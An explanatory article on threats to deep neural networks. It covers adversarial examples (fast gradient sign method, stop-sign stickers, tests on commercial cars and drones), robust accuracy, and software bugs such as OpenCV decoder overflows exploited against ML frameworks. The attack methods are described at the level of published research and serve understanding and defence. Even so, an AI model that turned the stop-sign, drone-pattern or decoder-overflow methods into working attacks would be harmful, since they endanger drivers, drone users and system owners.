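# Software attacks and adversarial examples as threats to deep neural networks

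## Robustness, adversarial examples and software break-ins

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the outputs match a large collection of examples, so programmers don't write the rules for the task themselves. Hospitals use these models to analyze scans, carmakers use them to read road signs, and many companies now use them to answer customers.

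An attacker can make a deep neural network fail by crafting an input that it gets wrong, called an adversarial example, without altering anything else. The attacker can instead break into the computers that feed, store or run the network, as intruders have done to other computers for decades. People use "robust" in two ways, and whether a break-in can make a network less robust depends partly on which they mean.

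### What an attacker can change

A model can be written as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel in each colour) and θ is the full set of parameters. If the model is a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, f returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

Mathematically, the input x and the parameters θ completely determine the output of f. In a product, computing and using that output involves many components. For example, camera software delivers the picture, an image library shrinks it to the size the model expects, other code loads θ from a file into memory, a machine-learning library carries out the multiplications on a processor or graphics chip, and another component acts on the result. An attacker can therefore target the input x, the parameters θ, or the software or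 hardware that computes f.

A change to the input x corrupts the answer only for that input, while a change to the parameters θ can affect the answer to every later input until someone restores the original parameters. A change to the program can have either effect. It can also bypass the model and return any output the attacker chooses, in which case the parameter file may still match the original exactly.

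An attacker can alter x before the camera takes the picture, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, which requires no access to any computer. Software can also alter x by editing the picture on its way from the camera to the model, but someone has to break in to install it. Either way, the model receives numbers that differ from the true ones.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Engineers usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. To test it on altered inputs, researchers add a perturbation δ to an input x, so that the model receives x + δ, and limit the size of δ to at most ε. A common limit applies to each input value separately, so no pixel may change by more than ε. Other limits cap the Euclidean length of δ or the number of pixels that change.

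Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every perturbation up to size ε. An input x with the true label y counts towards it only if

f(x + δ; θ) gives the answer y for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε at each position i.

A perturbation of zero is among those allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it requires a model to classify an input correctly under every allowed perturbation. A single bad perturbation proves that the model fails on that input, but an attack that finds none proves very little, since a better attack might succeed. Testing a model against known attacks therefore gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, which researchers have repeatedly mistaken for the real figure. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards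 and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe how one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another team bypassed thirteen defences.

A minimum level of robustness is hard to guarantee. One way to do so is randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. For some inputs, this method provably ensures that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length can change the result.

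### Following the gradient

Training uses a loss, J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model's output for input x gets further from the right answer y. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, showing how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Training computes the gradient with respect to the parameters θ and adjusts them in the direction that lowers the loss.

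An attacker can run the same machinery the other way round. The attacker holds θ fixed, computes the gradient with respect to x, and moves the input uphill. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ J is the gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel with a non-zero slope moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. The size of the slope doesn't matter because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving each of these pixels as far as the limit allows increases the loss the most, as long as the slopes stay constant over the step.

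Later attacks take many small steps instead of one. Projected gradient descent, which most evaluations of defences use, recomputes the gradient after each step and moves the input back into the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside.

Computing the gradient requires white-box access, which means knowing the model's architecture and parameters. An attacker without it can still send the model inputs and estimate the gradient from the scores it returns. Recent black-box methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also build a substitute model and craft adversarial examples against it, which often fool the original model too.

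### A worked linear example

The method is easiest to see in a model with no layers. The model has three inputs with weights (2, 1, 0), and its score is the weighted sum of the inputs. A positive score is correct. The input (1, 1, 0) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3, so the model is right.

Now let each input value move by up to ε. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers the first value by ε, which costs 2ε, and lowers the second by ε, which costs another ε. Moving the third achieves nothing, because its weight is zero. The worst-case score is

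3 − ε × (|2| + |1| + |0|) = 3 − 3ε.

At ε = 0.5, the input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the score is 1.5, so the model is still correct. At ε = 1.2, the input becomes (−0.2, −0.2, 0) and the score is −0.6, so the model is wrong. The score crosses zero at ε = 1. If this were the only test input, clean accuracy would be 100%, and robust accuracy would be 100% at ε = 0.5 and 0% at ε = 1.2.

The gradient formula finds the same attack. With a standard loss, the logarithm of 1 + e^(−score), the slopes at this input are about (−0.095, −0.047, 0). Their signs are (−1, −1, 0), so the attack lowers the first two values. The one-step method is exact for a linear model, so no other perturbation within the limit does more damage. The sum of the absolute weights determines the damage, and anyone able to rewrite the third weight could increase that sum without changing the score of 3.

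Random noise of the same size is much weaker than a directed attack. Suppose a separate coin flip decides whether each of the first two values goes up or down by 1.2. The score is then 6.6, 4.2, 1.8 or −0.6 with equal probability, so the model is still right three times out of four. The gap widens as the number of input values grows. With n input values and weights of average magnitude m, the worst-case shift in the score is εmn, while coin flips typically shift it by roughly εm√n if the weights are similar in size. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so a directed attack moves the score about 28 times as far as noise typically does, even though both change each pixel by the same amount.

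Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is a blank pixel and 1 is full ink. People can still read the digits at that level. A deeper model, a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, though its error on clean digits was around 1%. On ordinary photographs, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the output of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. These figures are from 2014, for models nobody would deploy now, but they show how far robust accuracy can fall below clean accuracy.

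### Why it works on deep models, and what helps

It is a little surprising that the one-step method works on deep neural networks, because they are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that popular designs behave almost linearly because that makes them easy to train, and that this near-linearity makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples. If so, an input and its adversarial version should lie in the same linear region, a patch of input space within which the model's output is exactly a weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the two inputs lay in different regions and the model was markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. This result contradicts the explanation, at least in its simple form, although the method still works. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation,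 that models rely on patterns which predict the label well but do not match anything a person would look for.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them with the correct labels. In the 2014 experiments, this cut the maxout model's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, about as expected from the linear arithmetic. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. No equivalent of a software update removes the problem while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

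People who attack deployed models may not use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of the results looked like the output of an optimisation method. The gradient method is perhaps best understood as a way to find out how bad attacks could get, rather than as a description of what attackers currently do.

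### The vocabulary of break-ins

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. It may be as small as a missing check on the length of an input. Publicly catalogued vulnerabilities get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to them by the same name. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, often a piece of code or a specially crafted file. If it lets the attacker read or change a system without permission, the result is called a break-in, or compromise.

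Attackers can break into a computer without an exploit, for example by using a stolen password or by phoning an employee and persuading them to install software. Malware is software that acts for an attacker on a victim's computer, however it got there. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker intercepts and changes data as it travels between two devices, such as a camera and the computer that runs the model.

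What an intruder can do next depends on access privileges, the permissions that an operating system grants to each user and program. An ordinary account may be able to read a file but not change it, while an administrator can do nearly anything. Attackers who start with few privileges often look for a second vulnerability that gives them more. An attacker who can read a neural network's parameter file can steal the model, but needs write permission to alter the parameters θ in that file. A man in the middle may be able to alter the input x without an account on the machine that runs the model.

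Security engineers classify the harm from an attack by which of three goals it violates. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. An adversarial example violates integrity because it makes the model produce outputs its owner did not intend. Denial of service violates availability by making a system crash, hang or become too slow to use. An attacker can sometimes cause this through the model's input alone, as in an energy-latency attack, where a crafted input makes the model use far more time and power than usual.

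One kind of security violation can make another easier. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI models that run on phones, describes a tool that extracts a model from an app and converts it into a form that supports gradient computation, which phone software normally leaves out. The loss of confidentiality thus gives an attacker white-box access to the model, which allows better adversarial examples.

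### Input-level and model-level attackers

Huang and colleagues sort attackers by where they intervene. An input-level attacker controls the data that reaches the model during inference, when the trained model runs on new inputs, but does not tamper with the model or the device. A model-level attacker has access to the stored model and either copies it or alters its weights or structure so that ordinary inputs produce the results the attacker wants. The two levels correspond closely to x and θ.

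The survey's remaining type, the execution-level attacker, mostly eavesdrops rather than changing the program that computes f, recovering private data or the model itself from memory or from clues such as power consumption. Attacks that change the program appear elsewhere in the survey. In one, researchers repackaged Android apps with extra code that interfered with the resizing, rotation or colour adjustment of images, so the model received the wrong numbers even though its weights and the user's photograph were unchanged. Huang and colleagues class this as an input-level attack, but it would be at least as natural to call it a change to the program that takes effect through x.

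They also consider adversarial examples less practical than readers may expect. On a phone, the owner decides what the camera sees, so it is a strong assumption that an attacker can control the input. The model, however, ships with the app, which makes it easy for an attacker to steal and study. This access helps less with sabotage, since an altered model harms nobody until it gets onto someone else's phone.

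The NIST taxonomy is broader. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues list what an attacker might control: the inputs at test time, the model's parameters, the training data or its labels, the source code of the learning algorithm, or only the ability to send queries. An attacker who controls the training data can shape θ indirectly, before the model is in use. An attacker can also insert a trojan, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, either through the training data or by changing the parameters directly.

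Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to conventional cybersecurity. Their taxonomy therefore covers an attacker who rewrites a model's parameters, but not the vulnerability that let the attacker do so. The 2025 edition is still the latest final version. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which take actions as well as produce answers.

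### Two senses of robustness

In the narrow sense, a robust model gives right answers under small perturbations. Robust accuracy measures how often it does so. The word can also describe a system that keeps working under attack. Vassilev and colleagues use this broader sense for algorithms and systems that can withstand the whole range of security and privacy attacks in their field.

Almost any successful sabotage reduces robustness in the broad sense, but robustness in the narrow sense, measured as robust accuracy, depends only on f, θ, ε and the test inputs. If an intruder crashes the server, the model's robust accuracy is unchanged, even though nobody can use the model. It is also unchanged when a man-in-the-middle attacker replaces one image with another. The attacker need not keep the change within ε, and the model may even classify the substituted image correctly.

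An attacker can lower robust accuracy only by changing θ or the program. Stealing θ does not lower it, because the definition already covers every perturbation within the limit, including those that no attacker has found. But a thief with white-box access can find worst-case perturbations much more easily, and so will fool the model more often.

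## Altered road signs, an attack that needs no break-in

An attacker can make a model misread a road sign by putting a few stickers on it, without altering the car, its software or the model. The camera still records the scene accurately and passes on the true pixels, so an inspection of the software or the parameters θ would find nothing wrong.

### The stop-sign stickers

Early adversarial examples existed only as digital files. Researchers at first doubted that the effect would survive a camera, which smooths out fine noise, according to *Hidden Messages Fool AI*, a news article in Communications of the ACM. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45".

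A perturbation computed for a single photograph is of little use on a road, where distance, angle and light keep changing. Eykholt and colleagues therefore looked for one perturbation δ that works on average over many photographs of the sign, by minimising

λ‖M·δ‖ + P(δ) + the average over i of J(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y*).

The xᵢ are photographs of the sign under different conditions, and y* is the label the attacker wants. J is the usual loss, measured here against y*, so lowering it pushes the model towards "Speed Limit 45". M is a mask of zeros and ones that confines the change to patches resembling graffiti, and Tᵢ turns and scales those patches to fit the sign in each photograph. P penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and λ sets the weight given to keeping the change small.

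The team attacked a small classifier they had trained on 17 common American signs, which was 91% accurate on unaltered images. They photographed the stickered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time, though it had labelled the unaltered sign correctly throughout. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a phone from about 250 feet away, and checked every tenth frame. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of those frames. On a second classifier, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, the attack succeeded from 80% of the fixed positions and in 87.5% of the checked frames.

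The 100% result was more fragile than it looks. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The team also cropped every picture to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the first classifier gave the target label about 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind about 90% of the time.

A car needs a detector, a model that finds signs in the whole scene and names them, because nobody crops its pictures. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites tests by Lu and colleagues in which these stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method fooled one detector, YOLO.

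The stickers also fall outside the usual definition of a small perturbation, which lets every pixel change by at most a small amount ε. They cover only part of the sign but change those pixels completely. A model with perfect robust accuracy under the ε limit could therefore still misread a sign with stickers on it.

### White-box access and transfer

Eykholt and colleagues assumed the attacker had white-box access, reasoning that someone could reverse-engineer a close approximation of a car's model. They left attacks without such access as an open question.

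An attacker without a copy of the car's model can use a substitute, such as a public sign detector. This works through transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool others trained for the same task. A likely reason is that models trained on similar pictures learn to rely on similar patterns. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) also notes that many developers start from the same freely available image models. An attacker can therefore guess part of the target's design. But transfer is unreliable. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with white-box access.

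### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial sign-recognition system, but did not establish whether other cars were also vulnerable. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from popular brands in the United States. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say exactly which cars they had tested.

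The team rebuilt three published attacks, including the stop-sign method, each designed to hide a sign from the car. They made each attack with two substitute models and tried it on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations. The team ran each combination three times.

The attack worked on every run in two of the 30 combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign function, and failed on every run in the other 28. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between models. One of the two successes used the 2017 stop-sign method, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in earlier tests. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

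Part of the explanation may be how the cars store what they detect. Laboratory studies usually score each video frame separately and average the results, but the software in three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it. When Wang and colleagues showed these cars a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, the cars still responded to the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a system therefore has to work during the whole approach, while one that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

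Suppose a car has m chances to register a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability s, independently of the others. Hiding a real sign requires success at all m, which has probability sᵐ, while making a false one appear requires only one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. If s = 0.5 and m = 5, these probabilities are about 3% and 97%. The gap is probably smaller in reality, because stickers that fail in one frame will often fail in the next. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to their measurements on laboratory models, the stop-sign method's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even with white-box access.

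They did not try false signs on the commercial cars, so the easier attack remains untested there. (An intruder on a car's internal computer network could insert a fake stop sign without printing anything.)

But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that the two attacks fooled did store stop signs, and the one car that did not store them resisted all six attacks it faced. The models in these cars may differ too much from the substitutes. The tests took place on a rooftop car park at 5 miles per hour, which gives a camera more chances to register a sign than normal speed would. The 6.67% may therefore understate the risk on a road, and it is a rough figure because it comes from only four cars.

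Results on drones are less reassuring. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a pattern printed on an umbrella to attack drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around its target and keeps its distance by holding the box at a constant size. The pattern shrinks the box, so the software calculates that the person has moved away and flies the drone closer. With white-box access to a drone they had built, the team pulled it within reach every time. They also captured or crashed commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir without inside knowledge of the models. A drone acts on each new frame, so it lacks the protection a car gets from remembering a stop sign it has already detected.

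### Why no patch removes the weakness

A programmer can fix most software vulnerabilities by correcting a mistake in the code. An adversarial example works even when the code is correct. The model computes the function that training produced, and the attacker has found an input for which that function gives the wrong answer. To correct that answer, the developer has to change the model's parameters θ, usually by retraining, without making the answers to other inputs worse.

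Many proposed shortcuts have failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that bypassed seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Some defences had only made the gradient useless for finding perturbations that fool the network, and an attacker could still find them by searching another way.

Adversarial training works on the parameters themselves. It chooses θ to minimise the average over the training data of

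max J(θ, x + δ, y), taken over every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

For each batch of training pictures, the inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation within the limit, and the outer step adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. The search has to start again each time θ changes, because the perturbation that was most damaging under the old parameters may have little effect under the new ones. Raff and colleagues estimate that this takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

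Robustness is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε set at 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so an attacker can overturn about a fifth of its correct answers. The best ordinary model had a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on clean pictures.

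The 75.28% is only an upper bound, because it comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard test. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the robust models averaged 46.69% robust accuracy and 73.12% clean accuracy at half that ε, while the best ordinary model reached 91% on clean pictures. Robust training accounts for only part of this gap, since many of the robust models also have weaker designs. When Bunzel compared CIFAR-10 models of the same or similar design, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points instead of 12.01.

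Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how many inputs are attacks. Raff and colleagues compare the expected cost of errors with and without robust training, and the CIFAR-10 figures show what the comparison involves. Let p be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The error rates are then

ordinary model: 0.5% × (1 − p) + 100% × p

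robust model: 6.4% × (1 − p) + 24.72% × p.

The two models make the same number of mistakes overall when p is about 7%, and below that the ordinary model makes fewer. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the point at which the two models do equal harm falls below 0.1%. The developers of a photo-sorting app and of a bank's fraud detector could reasonably make opposite choices from the same accuracy figures.

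### How often attackers use adversarial examples

There is little evidence that attackers outside research use the methods common in the research literature. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack systems containing a model mostly guess or use simple tricks, because these take less effort. The analyst firm Gartner had predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. In slides for a talk on the paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report that they found no incidents stemming from adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI.

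The cropped and blurred phishing pages mentioned earlier come from the same work. In July 2022 alone, a commercial detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the few that the researchers examined closely used tricks known for decades. The work also covers a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

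Textbook attacks can also be hard to carry out on deployed systems. At Facebook, spam has to get past several layers of filters, some of which use no machine learning, and the sender may find out late or never whether it got through. This makes it hard for an attacker to collect the scores that black-box methods need.

Practitioners have given the threat low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to respond to such attacks and worried mainly about poisoned training data. In a 2022 survey covering hundreds of practitioners, the general view of countermeasures was "Why do so?" The head of AI at the security company Sophos argued that computing an adversarial example takes less effort than building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature. These are opinions about priorities, though, and developers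 who have never looked for attacks cannot tell how many there are.

Newer work adds little evidence of real attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases of attacks on models, and most were research demonstrations or weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the company. The case with an obvious criminal payoff was a $77 million invoice fraud against a Chinese tax office, in which the thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check.

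*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from the phishing pages, presenting them as a sign that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. The disagreement is largely about the term "adversarial example", which covers a page with a blurred logo even though its maker needed no gradient. An attacker could also make random changes and keep the ones that help, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests.

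Poor detection could partly explain the lack of reported attacks. A misread sign leaves no altered file or suspicious login, and it looks like any other mistake the model makes. The phishing study covered only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed the best attacks, which produce a confident wrong answer, as the handwritten digits did. *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, which gathers 32 AI security incidents, notes that published reports leave out too much about the company and the application for anyone to investigate the attackers' motives. A slide by Apruzzese and colleagues on whether real attackers compute gradients reads "We cannot prove it (yet)."

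Low incentives probably explain more. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can remove it. Raff and colleagues point out that an intruder able to alter a hospital scan could more easily alter the patient's record, and that malware authors can already disguise their files with off-the-shelf tools. They expect the incentive to grow as companies fix their ordinary security problems, because adversarial examples will eventually be the easiest attack left. For now, they see the strongest case for robust models where attackers can study the model closely, either because it ships inside a product such as antivirus software or because a break-in has exposed it.

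## Bugs in machine-learning software

A picture often reaches a model as a file, which a program has to decode into pixel values before the model can use it. If the decoder has a bug, an attacker may be able to write a file that triggers it. The model can then give a wrong answer, or none at all, even though the model itself works as its developers intended. Two groups of researchers made this argument in 2017, when most work on attacking models was about adversarial examples.

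### Steered fuzzing

*Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017) starts from the difference between a machine-learning algorithm and its implementation, the code that carries it out. Researchers studying adversarial examples assumed the code was correct and looked for inputs that the algorithm handles badly, whereas Stevens and colleagues looked for inputs that the code handles badly. A parser, the part of a program that reads a file, may skip a check on the file's contents. A number may lose digits when the software converts it to a less precise format. A calculation may produce NaN, a special "not a number" value that spreads to every later calculation using it. If the loss is NaN on every training example, training can run forever without improving the model.

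Programmers often find bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and recording which ones crash it. A wrong prediction doesn't crash the program, so an ordinary fuzzer misses it. Stevens and colleagues addressed this with a method they called steered fuzzing, which modifies the program to exit normally when a file would have crashed the parser and to crash when it reaches a wrong decision. The fuzzer then ignores parser crashes and reports wrong decisions.

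The team tried this on OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. They started with a head-and-shoulders photograph in which OpenCV's sample program found a face. After 10.1 million alterations, the fuzzer produced a file in which the program found no face. Google Photos shows the file as an ordinary portrait, but OpenCV decoded it wrongly and passed a damaged picture to the face detector. The method produced such a file in all five trials.

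They also attacked Malheur, a program that sorts malware into families. A corrupted archive file made Malheur write past the end of a region of memory and over its feature matrix, the table of numbers that describes every sample in the batch. One malicious file could therefore change how Malheur grouped files that other people had submitted. For the demonstration, they had to turn off address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a standard protection that puts a program's data at unpredictable places in memory. A real attacker would need another flaw to get past it.

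A third target was scikit-learn, a popular Python library of machine-learning methods. Very large numbers in the training data lost precision during conversion, which drastically changed the parameters of the trained model. The team found this bug by reading the code, because their fuzzer did not work with Python.

In total they found seven bugs and could exploit six. The three that received CVE numbers all let an attacker crash the program or run code on the computer. None of the bugs that only caused wrong predictions or groupings received a number, and maintainers labeled many of them "WONTFIX". Maintainers were used to treating crashes, but not wrong answers, as security problems.

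None of these targets was a deep neural network. The face detector was an older kind of classifier, and the scikit-learn bug affected linear regression. But OpenCV damaged the portrait before the detector received it, so a neural network using the same decoder would have received the same damaged picture.

### How a malformed file changes an answer

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) extended the argument to deep learning in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*. They examined Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three popular frameworks (collections of ready-made code for building and running neural networks). A developer can use a framework to write a classifier in a few dozen lines, but those lines depend on much more code written by others. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines, Torch more than 590,000 and Caffe more than 127,000. Caffe also relied on 137 outside libraries, TensorFlow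 on 97 Python modules and Torch on 48 Lua modules.

Xiao and colleagues found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVE numbers. All 15 were in packages that the frameworks depended on, including 11 in OpenCV, so a developer could not have found them by reading only the framework's own code.

To see how a flaw in a decoder can change an answer, let b be the bytes of a picture file and D the decoder. The whole program computes

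answer = f(D(b); θ).

With an ordinary adversarial example, D correctly delivers the altered pixels x + δ, and f misclassifies them. With the damaged portrait, D(b) differs from the picture that a person sees on opening the file, so the detector may be correct to report no face in the pixels it received.

A decoder can also corrupt data other than the picture. A program keeps its pictures, parameters and results in different parts of memory, and the decoder copies data from the file into a space reserved for that data. If it copies more than the space can hold, the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to that space.

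One of the OpenCV flaws was in the decoder for bitmap files, which can contain a palette, or list of colours. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes for the palette, enough for 256 colours of 4 bytes each, but the decoder used the number of colours given in the file without checking it. A file that declared 300 colours would supply 1,200 bytes, and the last 176 would overwrite neighbouring data. Those bytes come from the file, so the attacker chooses them.

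The effect depends on what the bytes replace. If they replace the stored result, the program reports a class that the model did not predict. Xiao and colleagues thought another bitmap flaw made this possible, but they did not report a working example. If the bytes replace the address of the instructions that the processor will run next, the attacker can make the program skip the model or run the attacker's own code. Using the palette flaw, the team gave a malformed picture to a sample Caffe classifier and gained remote control of a command line on the computer running it. An attacker can then do whatever the classifier's user account has permission to do, which may include rewriting θ.

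The third outcome was a hang. NumPy, a library that TensorFlow uses for arithmetic, had a function that looped forever when given an empty list, so a crafted sound file could freeze a sample program that classified city noises.

In all these attacks, the function f and the stored parameters θ are correct when the malformed file arrives. Robust accuracy therefore doesn't predict whether the attack will work, and adversarial training doesn't prevent it. The attack depends on whether an attacker can get a file to the decoder. A model that gets its pixels directly from a built-in camera is less exposed, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledged. But if the camera sends its pictures to a cloud server, an attacker could work out the format it uses and send malformed data directly to the server.

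### Is a software exploit "strictly more powerful"?

Stevens and colleagues claimed that exploiting bugs allows "strictly more powerful attacks" than the classic adversarial methods. Their OpenCV attack did not depend on what the model had learned, and the finished file worked on the first attempt. Their Malheur attack could alter inputs that the attacker had not supplied.

This argument is strong wherever an exploitable bug exists. Adversarial examples made for one model often fail on another, as the tests on commercial cars showed. A decoding bug has the same effect on every program that uses the faulty version of the library, whichever model receives the decoded data. An attacker who can run code on the computer can also return any answer to any input, including any answer an adversarial example could produce.

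"Strictly" is too strong, though, if taken literally. Most bugs give an attacker much less than full control. The decoding bug could hide a face, but it would not by itself make a classifier read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". The attacker also needs a way to deliver the file. Someone on the pavement with a sheet of stickers can change what a car's camera records, but can't make the camera produce a malformed file.

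Ordinary defences work better against bugs, too. Stevens and colleagues collected 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV and tried opening each one in a second image library first. That simple check stopped all but seven. (It did not stop the altered portraits, which were valid JPEG files.)

The biggest difference between software bugs and adversarial perturbations is that programmers can fix a bug with an update, but have no equivalent fix for perturbations. In 2016, updates to Malheur and to libarchive, the library Malheur uses to unpack archives, ended the archive attack.

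Fixes can be slow, however. Stevens and colleagues wrote that OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged three flaws by January 2016 but still had not fixed them when the paper was written. Xiao and colleagues disputed part of this account, saying that OpenCV's developers had not confirmed the findings. Even a prompt fix protects only the computers whose owners install it. A good exploit gives an attacker more control than an adversarial example does, but over fewer systems and usually for less time.

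### The model as one part of a system

Kissner (2019), in *Hacking Neural Networks*, complained that research still concentrated on adversarial attacks while ignoring "a vast sea of simpler attacks". Sanghyun Hong, one of the researchers behind steered fuzzing, broadened the complaint in *Building Secure and Reliable Deep Learning Systems from a Systems Security Perspective* (2021), arguing that most earlier work treated a neural network as "an isolated mathematical concept". A deployed model also depends on hardware, system software, communication links and the people who operate it, and an attacker can target any of these.

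Hong thought that splitting the subject between two research communities had created a false sense of security. Machine-learning researchers believed that models tolerate small changes to their parameters, and systems researchers believed that random memory errors were a poor way to attack. Hong's bit-flip experiments, covered in a later section, contradicted both beliefs.

Hong proposed starting instead from properties that any secure system should have, such as keeping its secrets, and asking whether a neural network makes them harder to achieve. For secrecy, Hong found that it does. A neural network runs its layers in a regular order, and the time each layer takes depends on its size. Hong recovered the sequence and timing of the layers from traces that a running program leaves in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and used them to reconstruct two unusual designs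 without error. An attacker who does this learns the model's architecture, which is half of white-box access, without opening the model file.

### How many vulnerabilities there are

Later counts support the claim that machine-learning software has many flaws, but they are weaker evidence of how dangerous those flaws are. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, identified 3,049 vulnerabilities in five projects, using data up to January 2023. TensorFlow accounted for 2,154, OpenCV for 563, PyTorch for 217, Caffe for 70 and Keras for 45.

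At most 443 of these, about one in seven, had CVE numbers. The researchers found the others by searching the projects' records for terms such as "crash" and "overflow" and reading the results. Their examples include a division-by-zero bug in Keras, and it is unclear whether an attacker could exploit it. The differences between projects partly reflect how they keep records. TensorFlow had 407 official entries and PyTorch only one, but TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that maintained its own list of security advisories.

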